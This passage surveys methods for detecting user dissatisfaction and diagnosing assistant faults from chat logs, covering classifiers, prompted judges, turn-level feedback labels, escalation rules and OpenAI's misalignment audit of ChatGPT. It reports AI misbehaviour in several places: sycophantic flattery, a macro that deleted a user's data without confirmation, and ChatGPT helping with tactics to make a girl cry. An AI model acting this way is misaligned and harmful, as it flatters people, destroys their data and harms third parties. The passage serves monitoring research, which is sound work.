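Self-reports capture displeasure that outsiders would miss, but the categories limit what users can report. Refusal had its own category, while sycophancy appeared under both accuracy and "format and attitude", so the category counts don't show how common sycophancy was. The team also excluded papers on risks such as over-reliance when it drew up the categories. Because the reports capture displeasure, flattery that users enjoyed would be missing from the data.

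Kim and colleagues also found that users often did nothing to address their dissatisfaction, and that when they did try, 72% of it remained unresolved. Many unhappy users therefore keep sending messages that contain no objection.

### Several failures in one conversation

The 511 dissatisfying replies average about 1.7 per conversation. An assistant might misread a request, correct itself, and then invent a source. A single label for the whole conversation, like the one many classifiers give a review, would hide both the correction and the second failure.

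A whole conversation also contains the assistant's words, which can mislead a sentiment classifier. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues tested one based on RoBERTa. Its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for frustrated users and for everyone else, was 0.65 on the user's last message and 0.34 on the full conversation. Given the full conversation, it flagged 92% of the frustrated users but also 89% of the others. The researchers found that the system's own apologies caused errors, since "I'm sorry" sounds negative whoever writes it.

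The company had been detecting frustration with a list of swear words, insults and words for negative emotions. Every conversation it flagged was truly frustrated, but it found only 1% of the frustrated conversations. The researchers saw users express frustration more often by repeating requests and rejecting suggestions than by using angry language.

GPT-4o did much better with instructions that described frustration, the purpose of the calls and who had said what. It scored 0.86 on full conversations and 0.67 when it received only the last message. Long negotiations still caused false alarms for every method, because a caller who rejects five proposed appointments may be busy rather than frustrated.

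### Detecting self-reported dissatisfaction

Saito and colleagues asked how much dissatisfaction a program can detect from text when the users themselves supply the labels. They used the English conversations from the collection that Kim and colleagues had published. A message counted as dissatisfied if it came straight after a reply that the user had marked as dissatisfying, whatever the message said. After cleaning, they had 107 dialogues and 824 user messages, of which 147 (17.8%) were dissatisfied. (The match with Kim's 107 users is a coincidence.)

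Each method received four kinds of input: the assistant's reply alone, the user's next message alone, the two together, and the user's next message together with their previous one. The scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve, in percent, with the standard deviation over five random splits of the data. Random guessing would score about 17.8.

| Method | Reply only | Message only | Reply and message | Previous message and message |
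|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 32.0 ± 6.9 | 33.1 ± 2.7 | 33.0 ± 6.3 | 33.2 ± 3.1 |
| GPT-5.1, no examples | 20.3 ± 2.4 | 25.9 ± 2.5 | 19.9 ± 0.7 | 23.7 ± 2.0 |
| Local outlier factor | 26.2 ± 1.2 | 20.0 ± 2.1 | 27.5 ± 2.5 | 32.8 ± 4.6 |
| LUNAR | 25.3 ± 3.6 | 20.1 ± 3.4 | 28.6 ± 3.7 | 29.6 ± 7.8 |

BERT-small is a small language model that the team trained on part of the data. Local outlier factor and LUNAR are anomaly detectors, and the table shows their results with text representations from OpenAI. All the scores are low for practical use. BERT-small did almost as well when given the assistant's reply as when given the user's reaction to it, which suggests that the reaction often added little.

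GPT-5.1's low scores don't show that larger models are worse at this task. It had no training on these conversations, and it was prompted to give a yes-or-no label, while BERT-small produced a probability. Yes-or-no labels tend to do worse on a measure that rewards good ranking because they sort messages into only two groups.

#### Why the assistant's reply lowered GPT-5.1's score

GPT-5.1's score fell from 25.9 to 19.9, barely above guessing, when the reply was added. In one example from Saito and colleagues, ChatGPT had been explaining how to implement a search function when the user pasted a line of code, "displaySearchResults(results)", that didn't follow from the explanation. The user was not dissatisfied, and GPT-5.1 classified this correctly when given the line alone. When also given the reply, it labelled the user as dissatisfied. The researchers think it mistook the change of topic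 for displeasure.

The prompt may have contributed to this error. GPT-5.1 was instructed to flag anyone who "might be feeling dissatisfied", even if they didn't say so explicitly, and it could have treated the abrupt change of topic as a sign of dissatisfaction. One example isn't enough to establish what caused the whole drop.

More context helped GPT-4o on the appointment calls, so including the reply does not in itself hurt performance. Those calls had only two purposes, and the prompt described both. The labels also came from outsiders judging recorded conversations, whereas some of the ChatGPT users' dissatisfaction may never have appeared in what they wrote.

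#### Why the previous message helped anomaly detection

An anomaly detector looks for unusual cases and doesn't need examples of dissatisfaction. It represents the meaning of each text as a list of numbers, which it treats as a point in space. Local outlier factor then checks whether a point has fewer close neighbours than the points around it do. LUNAR makes a similar comparison with a neural network.

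The message "SHORTER" is hard to judge on its own because it contains so little information. Adding the user's earlier request for an Instagram bio gives the detector some context and lets it detect a change in how the user writes. This raised the score for local outlier factor from 20.0 to 32.8.

Saito and colleagues compared 30 dissatisfied messages that were easier to detect when the method also used the previous message to 24 that scored high either way. The first group was shorter, averaging 10 words compared with 28. It also differed more in style from the user's previous message, with a similarity of 0.74 compared with 0.93, where 1 means the same style. One user wrote "How do i uninstall wgcebas from my pc" and then "Isnt there other way to delete it". The method missed "5 more" because it was too similar to "10 more" to look unusual, but a binary classifier caught it.

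#### How far to trust the scores

With 30% of the data held out, each test set had roughly 250 messages, about 44 of them dissatisfied, so a few messages could change a score noticeably. LUNAR's best result has a standard deviation of 7.8 points, nearly as large as the 9.5 points it gained from using the previous message. The team also split the data by message, so messages from one conversation could be in both the training and the test set. This may have raised the scores of the methods that learned from the training data.

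The benefit of including the previous message did not clearly carry over to Polish, Spanish or Japanese, where adding the assistant's reply worked better. But the Polish data had only 20 dissatisfied messages and the Spanish data only six, so we can't say whether language or chance explains the difference.

The study also excluded 50 of the original 157 English dialogues, almost a third, because the user quit right after a dissatisfying reply. No method that relies on the user's next message can detect these cases.

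### When users change their minds

Sometimes a user's messages are inconsistent. Wang, Zhu and Ning (2026), in *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue*, sort a new message into one of three classes. It is normal dialogue if it fits the earlier requirements. It is an explicit revision if the user openly changes one of them, for example with "change it to". It is an implicit conflict if it is incompatible with an earlier requirement but the user doesn't acknowledge the change.

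Their example is a user who plans a quiet weekend trip with his wife and children, and later asks the assistant to add a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. The user hasn't said that the children are staying home. Suppose the assistant adds both, and the user objects that the children can't go. The complaint is genuine, but the assistant did what the user had just asked. Its fault, if any, was not checking whether the children were still coming.

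Explicit revisions can resemble complaints even more closely. A user who asked for a casual email and now wants a formal one may write "no, make it formal". The message rejects the last reply and repeats the task, and the prompt that Hernandez Caralt and colleagues used lists both as signs of frustration.

An analyst can separate the two by comparing the reply with the requirements that applied when the assistant wrote it. For example, "make it 200" is a change of mind if the user had asked for 500 words and got 500, but a complaint if the user had asked for 200 and got 500. This check can't settle the "SHORTER" case, because the user had stated no limit.

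General-purpose models are poor at noticing implicit conflicts. Wang and colleagues tested them on 300 dialogues, 127 of which contained such a conflict. Kimi K2.6 had the highest recall of these models at 55%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 43% and GPT-5.5 at 11%. A much smaller model that the team trained for the task reached 84%. It worked best when given only the beginning and end of each assistant reply. Removing the replies completely or including them in full each lowered its overall F1 by about 2.5 points.

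These figures come from conflicts that people wrote for the test. The team had first looked for natural conflicts in 152 WildChat dialogues that a model had rated as highly suitable, but annotators could not reliably identify any. Implicit conflicts may be rare in ordinary use, or too subtle for an outsider to recognise. Explicit revisions occurred naturally in small numbers and are probably the more common source of false complaints.

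### Adapting the review methods

| Review technique | Verdict | What to do with conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Harm codebook | Keep | Use the same categories, so that counts from both channels are comparable |
| Labelling a sample by hand before seeing the model's output | Keep | Include conversations in which the model found nothing |
| Storing the user's words beside the category | Keep | Store the earlier request and the assistant's reply as well |
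| Aspect extraction | Change | Allow aspects that nobody typed, such as the length of a reply |
| Polarity labels | Change | Record whether the assistant, the user or an outside event caused the feeling |
| Prompted language models | Change | Mark who wrote each message and which one to judge; test with and without the assistant's replies |
| Topic modelling | Change | Run it on short descriptions of the faults, since raw messages mostly reveal what the task was about |
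| Counting complaints | Change | Count affected users and conversations as well as messages, since one fault can prompt several objections |
| Removing near-identical texts | Change | Keep repeats within a conversation, where they may show an unmet request |
| Minimum length | Drop | Keep one-word messages, which may be the only evidence |
| Filtering by star rating | Drop | Sample from all conversations, since few have any rating |
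| One sentiment label for the whole text | Drop | Judge each user message separately, with its context |
| Negative words as the main detector | Drop | Search for them only as a cheap way to find the angriest users |

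## Labelling feedback turn by turn in conversation logs

An operator that judges each user message separately needs a fixed set of labels. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, proposed five, which Liu and colleagues later adopted. Each describes how a user responds to the assistant's last reply:

- **Positive feedback:** the user praises the reply, confirms it or says thank you.
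- **Rephrasing:** the user repeats or rewords the request.
- **Error without correction:** the user points out that the reply is wrong and adds nothing else.
- **Error with correction:** the user also explains what is wrong or how to fix it.
- **Asking for clarification:** the user asks for something that the reply should have included.

Any other message counts as no feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call these cues explicit because users put them into words, but they are implicit feedback as defined earlier, since nobody asked the user for a rating.

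The labels apply as follows to an invented six-turn conversation (counting only user turns) about a pancake recipe that serves four and uses 200 g of flour and 300 ml of milk.

| User turn | What the assistant had just done | The user's message | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing yet | "Scale this recipe from 4 people to 10" | None needed |
| 2 | Explained how to scale recipes in general | "I mean give me the amounts for 10" | Rephrasing |
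| 3 | Listed 400 g of flour | "That's wrong" | Error without correction |
| 4 | Apologised and listed 450 g | "No, 200 g for 4 is 500 g for 10" | Error with correction |
| 5 | Corrected the flour, but listed milk "as needed" | "How much milk exactly?" | Asking for clarification |
| 6 | Answered 750 ml | "Great, thanks" | Positive feedback |

If the user had then written "now suggest some toppings", that message would contain no feedback. The thanks in turn 6 applies only to the answer about milk.

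The labels describe only the user's reaction, so a flagged turn still needs a category from the harm codebook to identify the fault. Corrections are the most useful to an investigator because they usually contain the answer the user expected. Requests for clarification are the weakest evidence of a fault, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues regard them as a sign that the reply was at least going in the right direction.

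One of the three researchers read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, leaving out those that were offensive or not in English. Of the remaining 223, 77 (35%) contained feedback. These 77 had 101 cases of feedback: 37 rephrasings, 24 requests for clarification, 18 error reports with a correction, 13 error reports without one and 9 instances of praise. An operator that counted only rephrasings and error reports would have 68 cases instead of 101, so any published rate of "feedback" depends heavily on which labels it includes. Leaving out offensive conversations probably also removed some unsafe outputs.

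An earlier scheme had a category for users who ignore an error and carry on. Don-Yehiya and colleagues dropped it because the user's text alone doesn't show whether there was an error. Their labels therefore can't reveal invisible failures.

### The formal task

Liu and colleagues write a conversation as c = {u₁, m₁, …, uₙ, mₙ}, where uᵢ is the user's i-th message and mᵢ is the assistant's reply to it. A detector f takes the whole conversation and returns one label for each user turn after the first:

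f(c) = (y₁, …, yₙ₋₁), where yᵢ₋₁ is the label for uᵢ

The pancake conversation has six user turns, so it gets five labels. Liu and colleagues use three sets of labels. The binary set has "feedback" and "no feedback", so all five turns would count as feedback. The three-way set splits feedback into positive and negative, which gives four negatives and one positive. The fine-grained set has the five categories above plus "no feedback".

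Allowing only one label per turn occasionally loses information. Liu and colleagues found that five of 443 turns fit more than one category. When negative categories overlap, they keep the first that applies from this list: error with correction, error without correction, asking for clarification, rephrasing. Their rules also state that positive and negative feedback never overlap, but one of their examples contains both: "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step". A harm detector can avoid losing this information by storing every label that fits.

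The task also treats all feedback as being about the most recent reply, although Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users sometimes want to revise an earlier one. If the pancake user's feedback in turn 6 had been about the flour, the label would have applied to the reply about milk.

### Feedback by turn

Liu and colleagues labelled every user turn after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat. They later removed one LMSYS conversation because of an annotation error. Two of them independently labelled about half of the conversations. Their agreement on the three-way labels, measured by kappa, was 0.74, slightly higher than on the other two label sets. The table shows how many turns contained feedback.

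| User turn | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

These rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The LMSYS conversations came from the 77 in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. The WildChat conversations were a very small random sample, and the 86 turns in the last row come from conversations with at most 29 people. The rows add up to 148 and 179 turns, but the paper reports totals of 227 and 206 annotated turns.

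Feedback rates may be higher in later turns partly because users often leave after a good answer but send another message when they need a correction. An operator could therefore see more feedback per turn just because its conversations had become longer, so it should compare conversations of similar length.

### Why complete conversations are harder

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on two versions of the task. In the sparse version, each example had three messages (a request, a reply and the user's reaction), and the reaction was always feedback. In the dense version, the model received a whole conversation and had to label every turn. They compared their own prompt, which included four worked examples, with the one from Don-Yehiya and colleagues.

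| Prompt | Sparse precision | Sparse recall | Dense precision | Dense recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | 84.2% | 44.9% | 76.0% | 27.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | 100.0% | 69.2% | 61.1% | 35.9% |

The newer prompt found more feedback in complete conversations but raised more false alarms. Its precision was 61.1%. The breakdown of its results implies that about 67% of the turns contained feedback, so flagging every turn would have been more precise.

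With three labels, however, the newer prompt's recall for negative feedback was about the same on the sparse and dense versions (55.7% and 58.2%), while its precision fell from 68.8% on the sparse version to 29.9% on the dense one. The published averages imply that about a quarter of the dense turns were negative, so a turn flagged as negative was only slightly more likely to be negative than a random one.

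The dense accuracy was 41.6% with two labels and 55.4% with three. Merging positive and negative feedback into one class can't make a set of answers less accurate, so the two evaluations must have counted the turns differently. The exact figures therefore deserve little weight, but performance was much worse on complete conversations in both evaluations.

One likely reason is that in a complete conversation, unlike in the sparse version, the model has to separate feedback from ordinary follow-up questions, and people disagree about where the line is. One user in the data from Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked a model how it worked, got a short answer, and then wrote "Can I make you on my own computer?" Their program labelled this as asking for clarification, while the human reader treated it as a new question.

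Complete conversations are also harder to label because a model has to attach each label to the right message, and it can recognise rephrasing only by comparing a message with a request that may be ten turns back. Longer conversations are more likely to contain at least one labelling error. If a detector labels 90% of turns correctly and its errors are independent, it has a 59% chance of labelling all five turns of the pancake conversation correctly and a 12% chance of getting every label right in a conversation with 20.

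An operator could ask the model about one turn at a time, supplying the original request and the reply in question. This should reduce the bookkeeping errors but won't settle borderline cases, and it requires more model calls.

Detailed categories also seem to help. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, to extract feedback from the conversations they had labelled by hand. With the five categories in the prompt, it returned 134 passages, of which 58 were correct, a precision of 43% and a recall of about 58%. When they removed the categories and asked for any text that showed how satisfied the user was, it returned 693 passages, and none matched the hand labels. It often marked the user's original request, which can't be feedback because the assistant hasn't replied yet.

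Running the extractor on all of LMSYS-Chat-1M produced 173,859 examples. At 43% precision, roughly 99,000 of those would be false. The examples were intended as training data, and a model trained on the positive ones improved, but someone investigating harms would have to read all the false alarms.

### Stronger detectors since 2025

Newer models still do not detect dissatisfaction reliably, although they are much more capable than GPT-4o-mini, which was a small model even when Liu and colleagues tested it. In the UXBench tests described earlier, the most accurate of 26 models missed more than a third of the replies that had drawn bad reactions.

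*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed comparison of methods. The team used 6,474 replies from Chinese conversations in which 90 people planned recipes, gifts, trips or courses of study. The users rated each reply from 1 to 5, and the team counted a rating of 3 or below as dissatisfied. All the prompted methods used Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

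| Method | F1 for dissatisfied turns |
|---|---|
| Prompted model, no examples | 0.17 |
| BERT classifier | 0.23 |
| Copying the rating of a similar past reply to the same user | 0.24 |
| Prompted model with examples | 0.27 |
| Rubric learned from labelled conversations | 0.30 |
| Prompted model with a summary of the user's past ratings | 0.37 |

These detectors saw the request and the assistant's reply but not the user's next message, so they had to predict the user's reaction. Their scores therefore can't be compared with GPT-4o-mini's. The scores do suggest that a judge that ignores who the user is will often misjudge their reaction, because people differ in what they expect and how harshly they rate. On a subset of 20 users, a summary of past ratings raised F1 from 0.05 to 0.35. Replacing Qwen3-8B with GPT-5.4-mini in the finished system raised F1 only from 0.405 to 0.416.

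The best method can hide new faults from an operator. After the model scores the assistant's replies to a user in one type of task, the program ranks them and adjusts the scores to match the spread of that user's past ratings. If 10% of those ratings were 3 or below, about 10% of the new scores will be too, even if an update has made every reply worse. To detect a rise in low scores, an operator would have to use the unadjusted ones. The adjustment also requires a history of ratings, and few users rate enough replies to build one.

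### When to escalate a session

A detector may find several signals in one session, and the operator needs a rule for deciding which sessions deserve investigation. Zhao, Misra and Pandey (2026), in *TRACE*, describe one for AI agents, assistants that look up documents and use software tools to complete tasks. A judge model lists the signals of dissatisfaction in a session and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. A program then calculates a score:

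c = max over signals s of (weight of s × confidence in s)

It escalates the session if c is at least 0.7 or if a system error occurs, such as a failed database query. The thresholds in the last column are 0.7 divided by the weight.

| Signal | Weight | Confidence needed to escalate |
|---|---|---|
| System error | 1.0 | Any |
| Correction | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Repairing a misunderstanding, repetition or asking for clarification | 0.8 | 0.875 |
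| Negative sentiment, drifting off topic or giving up | 0.5 | Impossible |

Suppose a user writes "That's not right, the limit changed in October. Very annoying." The judge model labels this as a correction with a confidence of 0.75 and as negative sentiment with a confidence of 0.90. The products are 0.75 and 0.45, so c is 0.75 and the program escalates.

In another session, a user writes "this is so frustrating", asks about something else, and ends with "never mind, forget it". The model's scores are 0.95 for negative sentiment, 0.80 for drift and 1.00 for giving up. The products are 0.475, 0.40 and 0.50, so c is 0.50 and the program does nothing, although most people would consider this user the unhappier of the two.

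A signal with a weight of 0.5 can't cause escalation alone, because confidence is at most 1, so the product of the two can't reach the 0.7 threshold. Several such signals together can't cause it either, because the rule uses only the largest product. The paper is unclear about abandonment, which one appendix lists among the explicit signals that always lead to escalation and another gives a weight of 0.5.

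One way to combine weak signals is to calculate 1 − (1 − 0.475)(1 − 0.40)(1 − 0.50). This gives 0.84 for the second session, which would escalate it. The formula treats the signals as independent evidence, but one bad mood can produce all three, so using the formula would also cause more false alarms.

The confidence values may add little. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Mixtral rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it gave a 5 to more than 96% of the feedback cases. If a newer model did the same, TRACE would escalate every correction, repair, repetition and clarification, and none of the signals in the bottom row. Before relying on the values, an operator should check that high-confidence cases are correct more often than low-confidence ones.

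Zhao and colleagues tested detection on 75 synthetic sessions, 60 of them with a dissatisfied user. TRACE classified every session correctly, but so did a model given a simple prompt to judge whether the user was dissatisfied. The test was too easy to show whether the weights or the 0.7 threshold are well chosen. An operator could set them using its own labelled sessions, with a lower threshold where missing a harm would have serious consequences.

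Because the score measures displeasure, it can also miss dangerous outputs that don't displease the user. A user who writes "ok, I've stopped taking the tablets" expresses no dissatisfaction, so c would be zero. Unsafe outputs need a separate check that can escalate a session regardless of the user's mood.

### Keywords, classifiers, prompts and rubrics

A keyword pattern searches for phrases such as "that's wrong", "I meant" or "as I said". It takes almost no compute to run, and anyone can see why it flagged a message. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that vocabulary was usually enough to recognise praise, but that negative feedback was much more varied. A pattern would catch turn 3 of the pancake conversation, and perhaps turn 4, but would probably miss "How much milk exactly?" It would also flag a request to proofread a story containing the words "that's wrong". The frustration word list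 described earlier missed almost every case, so a low count from such a list doesn't show that frustration is rare.

With enough labelled examples, trained classifiers can learn to recognise indirect reactions that a list of phrases would miss. The BERT classifier in the comparison by Wang and colleagues did poorly, which they attributed to too little data for such varied users and tasks. But a small trained model did better than GPT-5.1 in the tests on self-reported dissatisfaction.

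The cost of labelling with a prompted model grows with the length of the conversations. Suppose an operator has a million conversations of 2,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) and pays $0.50 per million tokens. Having the model read each conversation once costs $1,000 in total, while sending the full conversation separately for each of five turns costs $5,000.

Filtering conversations by keyword before the model labels them saves money but limits which complaints the model can find. If the filter lets through 20% of the complaints and the model recognises 80% of those, the system finds 16% of all complaints. Also sending the model a random sample of the rejected conversations would show what kinds of complaint the filter misses.

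The remaining approach has a model write its own criteria from labelled conversations. Lin, Neville and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2024 as SPUR, short for Supervised Prompting for User Satisfaction Rubrics. Microsoft used it on conversations with the web version of Copilot, its assistant, and describes three steps:

1. A model reads labelled conversations and extracts the ways in which users express satisfaction or dissatisfaction.
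2. It summarises the most prominent patterns as a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring.
3. It applies the rubric to new conversations and rates how satisfied each user was.

According to *RUBICON* (2024), which describes a related method, SPUR learned about satisfaction from conversations that users rated thumbs-up and about dissatisfaction from those they rated thumbs-down. People can read the resulting rubric and remove a bad criterion, which is much harder with a trained classifier. But the rubric reflects only users who click the buttons, and if they upvote flattery, it could treat pleasure at being flattered as a sign of success.

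The final score can hide complaints too. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025), a study of how well an assistant's answers match the user's expertise, used SPUR's satisfaction score minus its dissatisfaction score, on a scale from −100 to 100. A conversation that scored 60 on both would get a zero, the same as one with no feedback. SPUR also sorts conversations only into satisfied and dissatisfied, so *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) had to treat scores around zero as neutral to compare it with other methods. An operator looking for harms should keep the two scores separate and look at every conversation with high dissatisfaction.

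| Method | Cost | Languages | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword pattern | Almost nothing | Needs a new list for each language, with slang and misspellings | Misses indirect complaints; flags quoted or pasted text |
| Trained classifier | Labelling at the start, then cheap | Needs labelled examples, or at least a test, in each language | Fails on new topics and kinds of complaint |
| Prompted model | Grows with every conversation and its length | Works in many without new training, but accuracy may vary | Mistakes follow-ups and changes of topic for complaints |
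| Learned rubric | Labelling and rubric writing, then the same as a prompted model | May miss ways of complaining that were absent from the labelled conversations | Repeats the biases of the people who rated; can hide mixed reactions |

There is little evidence on how well detection works across languages. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left non-English conversations out of their evaluation because their annotators couldn't read them, and Wang and colleagues tested only Chinese. An operator should label a sample in each of its main languages before comparing complaint rates between countries, since a lower rate may only mean that the detector misses more complaints in that language.

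### Leaving, regenerating and copying

Users also react without writing anything, and these actions are easy to count but hard to interpret.

Abandonment is the most common signal. Some users leave straight after a bad answer, as the study of self-reported dissatisfaction found, but satisfied users leave too. About two thirds of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M ended after a single reply, and many of those users presumably had what they needed. The TRACE prompt avoids some of this ambiguity by relying on phrases like "never mind", but this misses people who leave silently.

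Changing the subject is similarly unclear. TRACE treats drifting off topic as a sign that the user may have given up, while *BoRP* (2026), which scores users' acceptance of answers from 1 to 5, gives an unrelated new question a neutral 3. *BoRP* gives a related follow-up a 4 because the user seems to have accepted the answer and built on it, so "How much milk exactly?" could count as mild acceptance in *BoRP* and as negative feedback under the five categories.

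Many assistants also have buttons for regenerating or copying a reply. The interpretations of these actions below are based on how people ordinarily use the buttons.

| Action | What it may show | What else it may show | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving | The user gave up | The answer was enough, or the phone rang | Whether the same request appears in a new conversation soon afterwards |
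| Regenerating a reply | The answer was wrong or the assistant refused | The user wanted several versions, or the first reply was cut off | Whether the user goes back to the first version |
| Copying a reply | The answer was useful | The user wants to check it elsewhere, paste it into a rival assistant or post it as a complaint | Whether the user returns with a correction |

A user copying a response is a particularly poor sign that the response is safe. Someone who copies instructions for making a weapon probably got what they wanted, as did someone who copies a flattering assessment of their business plan.

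An operator can find out what an action means in its own product by having people read a random sample of replies that were followed by the action and another of replies that were not. If the readers found faults in 12% of regenerated replies and 4% of the others, regeneration would help the operator choose which conversations to read first, because faults would be three times as common among regenerated replies. Counting regenerations would still be a poor way to count faults, since 88% of the regenerated replies would have nothing wrong with them.

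## From an unhappy user to a diagnosed fault

A dissatisfaction flag shows that a user seemed unhappy, but the assistant may have done nothing wrong. The unhappiness can have at least four causes.

| Cause | Example | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant | It gives the wrong deadline for an appeal, and the user misses it | A fault |
| The user's request | The user asks for "something short", gets a paragraph and wanted one line | Usually no fault, unless the assistant should have asked |
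| A correct refusal | The assistant declines to forge a doctor's note, and the user swears at it | No fault |
| The topic | A user grows sadder while planning a funeral | No fault, unless the replies made things worse |

The causes often combine. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 249,834 Claude conversations from April and May 2026, using labels assigned by a model. They found friction in 49.7% of the conversations and attributed it to failures by both users and the model. Some of the friction was productive because it led users to clarify or refine what they wanted. An operator that counted all friction as fault would therefore overstate how often its assistant failed.

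The 49.7% is a rough estimate. Shao and colleagues tested each of their labels on ten public conversations, and the model at first agreed with human readers 56% of the time. They then revised the instructions until it agreed every time. Because they used these same conversations to revise the instructions, the perfect agreement is little evidence of how often the model would agree with human readers on new ones.

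Correct refusals are a particular problem because they reliably annoy people. Anthropic reports early results from a team at Oxford that found users pushed back more in conversations where Claude refused or disagreed with them. An operator that treated all pushback as evidence of a fault would respond to correct refusals by making the assistant more compliant.

### A pipeline for diagnosis

An operator can get from flags to faults in five steps.

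1. Select conversations in which the user's sentiment gets worse.
2. Have a judge model describe what the assistant did, quote the evidence and decide whether this explains the change.
3. Score the severity of each fault.
4. Cluster the diagnoses to find faults that recur.
5. Have people check each cluster against a sample of the conversations.

The first step selects conversations in which the user's sentiment changes, because the overall level often reflects the topic. It would select someone who starts out cheerful and becomes curt, but not someone who is angry at a landlord from the first message to the last. The funeral planner would still be selected, so the judge model has to rule out the topic as a cause.

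Capable judges are expensive to run on every conversation. OpenAI's LASER tool combines simple classifiers with reasoning models (language models that work through a problem before answering) to pick the conversations most worth evaluating.

In the second step, the judge needs a way to answer "no fault". Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question requires Claude to criticise every conversation, it will find something to criticise, however small, and the results will overstate how often and how seriously things go wrong. Asking the judge for quotations also helps, since a program can check that the quoted words appear in the conversation. This catches invented evidence but not a misreading of real evidence.

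The fourth step groups the diagnoses instead of the conversations, for the same reason that topic models work better on short descriptions of faults. Complaints about a lost spreadsheet and a lost photo album could then be in the same cluster if both were diagnosed as "gave instructions that deleted data without a warning".

### OpenAI's study of ChatGPT

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI carried out most of these steps on past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed their conversations to be used to improve its models. Judge models looked for worsening sentiment and then considered whether ChatGPT had done anything misaligned (roughly, anything at odds with what its developer intends) that could have caused it. They explained what went wrong, quoted the conversation and described the apparent effect on the user.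 Models then clustered and summarised the diagnoses. Sheahan writes that the judges have reviewed millions of conversations in several languages.

The main result is that conversations with worsening sentiment were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Users had described some of the faults themselves, while others showed only in a change of tone, and some seemed to have gone completely unnoticed.

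#### Severity and the choice of judge

The judges gave each fault a severity score from 0 (no misalignment) to 7 (most severe). To find out which models made good judges, OpenAI built a test set from ChatGPT conversations and from red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Human experts labelled each case's severity.

OpenAI compared three of its reasoning models, o1, o3 and GPT-5, as judges. GPT-5 had the highest F1 and o1 the lowest. GPT-5's severity scores were also the closest to the experts' judgements. Giving a judge more reasoning time helped too, but less than using a more capable model. The gain in F1 came from better recall, meaning that the stronger judges found faults that the weaker ones missed.

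Sheahan concludes that o1, then about a year old, had not been good enough for this kind of auditing. All three models are now out of date, and a current model would probably do better than GPT-5 did. But the test set had a larger share of problematic behaviour than real traffic does, so precision would be lower in deployment. The experts' labels also came from the company whose rules the judges were applying, so a high score mostly shows agreement with OpenAI's view of what is serious.

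Severity scores help decide what to investigate first, but adding them up can be misleading. Suppose one cluster has 400 cases of needless follow-up questions, each scored 1, and another has 20 cases of destroyed data, each scored 6. The totals are 400 and 120, so a list sorted by total severity would put the follow-up questions first. Reporting the number of cases at each severity level avoids this.

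#### The check against known differences

OpenAI also checked whether the judges could detect known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 without being told which faults to expect. The judges found that GPT-5's faults were more likely than GPT-4o's to involve tone, which matched complaints on social media that GPT-5 was less warm. They also found that GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements and was better at handling conversations that raised content-policy issues. GPT-5.1 improved on GPT-5 in following instructions, conversational flow, honesty and correctness, in line with OpenAI's internal evaluations.

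This is good evidence that the judges respond to real differences between models, but weaker evidence that any particular diagnosis is right, especially for a fault nobody knew about.

The problem with shares that affects counts of reviews may also affect the result about tone. Since GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements, tone could account for a larger share of its faults even if problems with tone were no more common. The complaints on social media suggest that this isn't the whole explanation, but we would need the rate of each fault per conversation to rule it out, and OpenAI didn't publish those rates.

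### The deleted data and the dating advice

Sheahan gives seven examples of faults that the judges found. These two show how much a diagnosis can depend on the user's reaction.

| | The Excel macro | The dating advice |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wanted | A macro (a small program inside a spreadsheet) to delete selected data under certain conditions | To make a girl they were interested in cry |
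| What the assistant did | Wrote code that deleted entire rows, without asking for confirmation or making a backup | Gave step-by-step advice and went along with increasingly extreme tactics |
| How the user reacted | Ran the code, then reported with surprise and annoyance that it had deleted all their data | Became anxious and tied their own worth to getting a response from her |
| Who was at risk | The user | The girl, and to some extent the user |
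| What the Model Spec requires | Stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions when appropriate | Avoiding negativity toward individuals |

The fault in the macro case came partly from the user's wording, which left it unclear whether the macro should delete only the cells in certain columns or the whole row, and partly from the assistant, which chose the more destructive reading without checking. A judge given only the request and the code might well have approved the reply, because the code fit one reading of the request. Sheahan notes that the fault would have been hard to detect if the user hadn't come back to explain what happened. An operator that gave its judge only the first exchange, to save money or to keep the user's mood from influencing the verdict, would probably miss cases like this.

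OpenAI classed the macro as a minor violation of the Model Spec, although the user had apparently lost all their data. Breaking a minor rule can have serious consequences, so it would be sensible to have the judge score the violation and its consequences separately. The consequences are harder to score because the judge has no information about whether the user had another copy of the spreadsheet.

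In the dating case, the user's distress led the judge to the right conversation, but it was partly unrelated to the assistant's fault. The rule that the assistant broke protects the girl, who wasn't in the conversation and couldn't complain. If the tactics had worked, the user might have been delighted, and a search for worsening sentiment would then have missed the conversation. The judge also had to weigh mixed evidence, since some of the assistant's advice encouraged respect.

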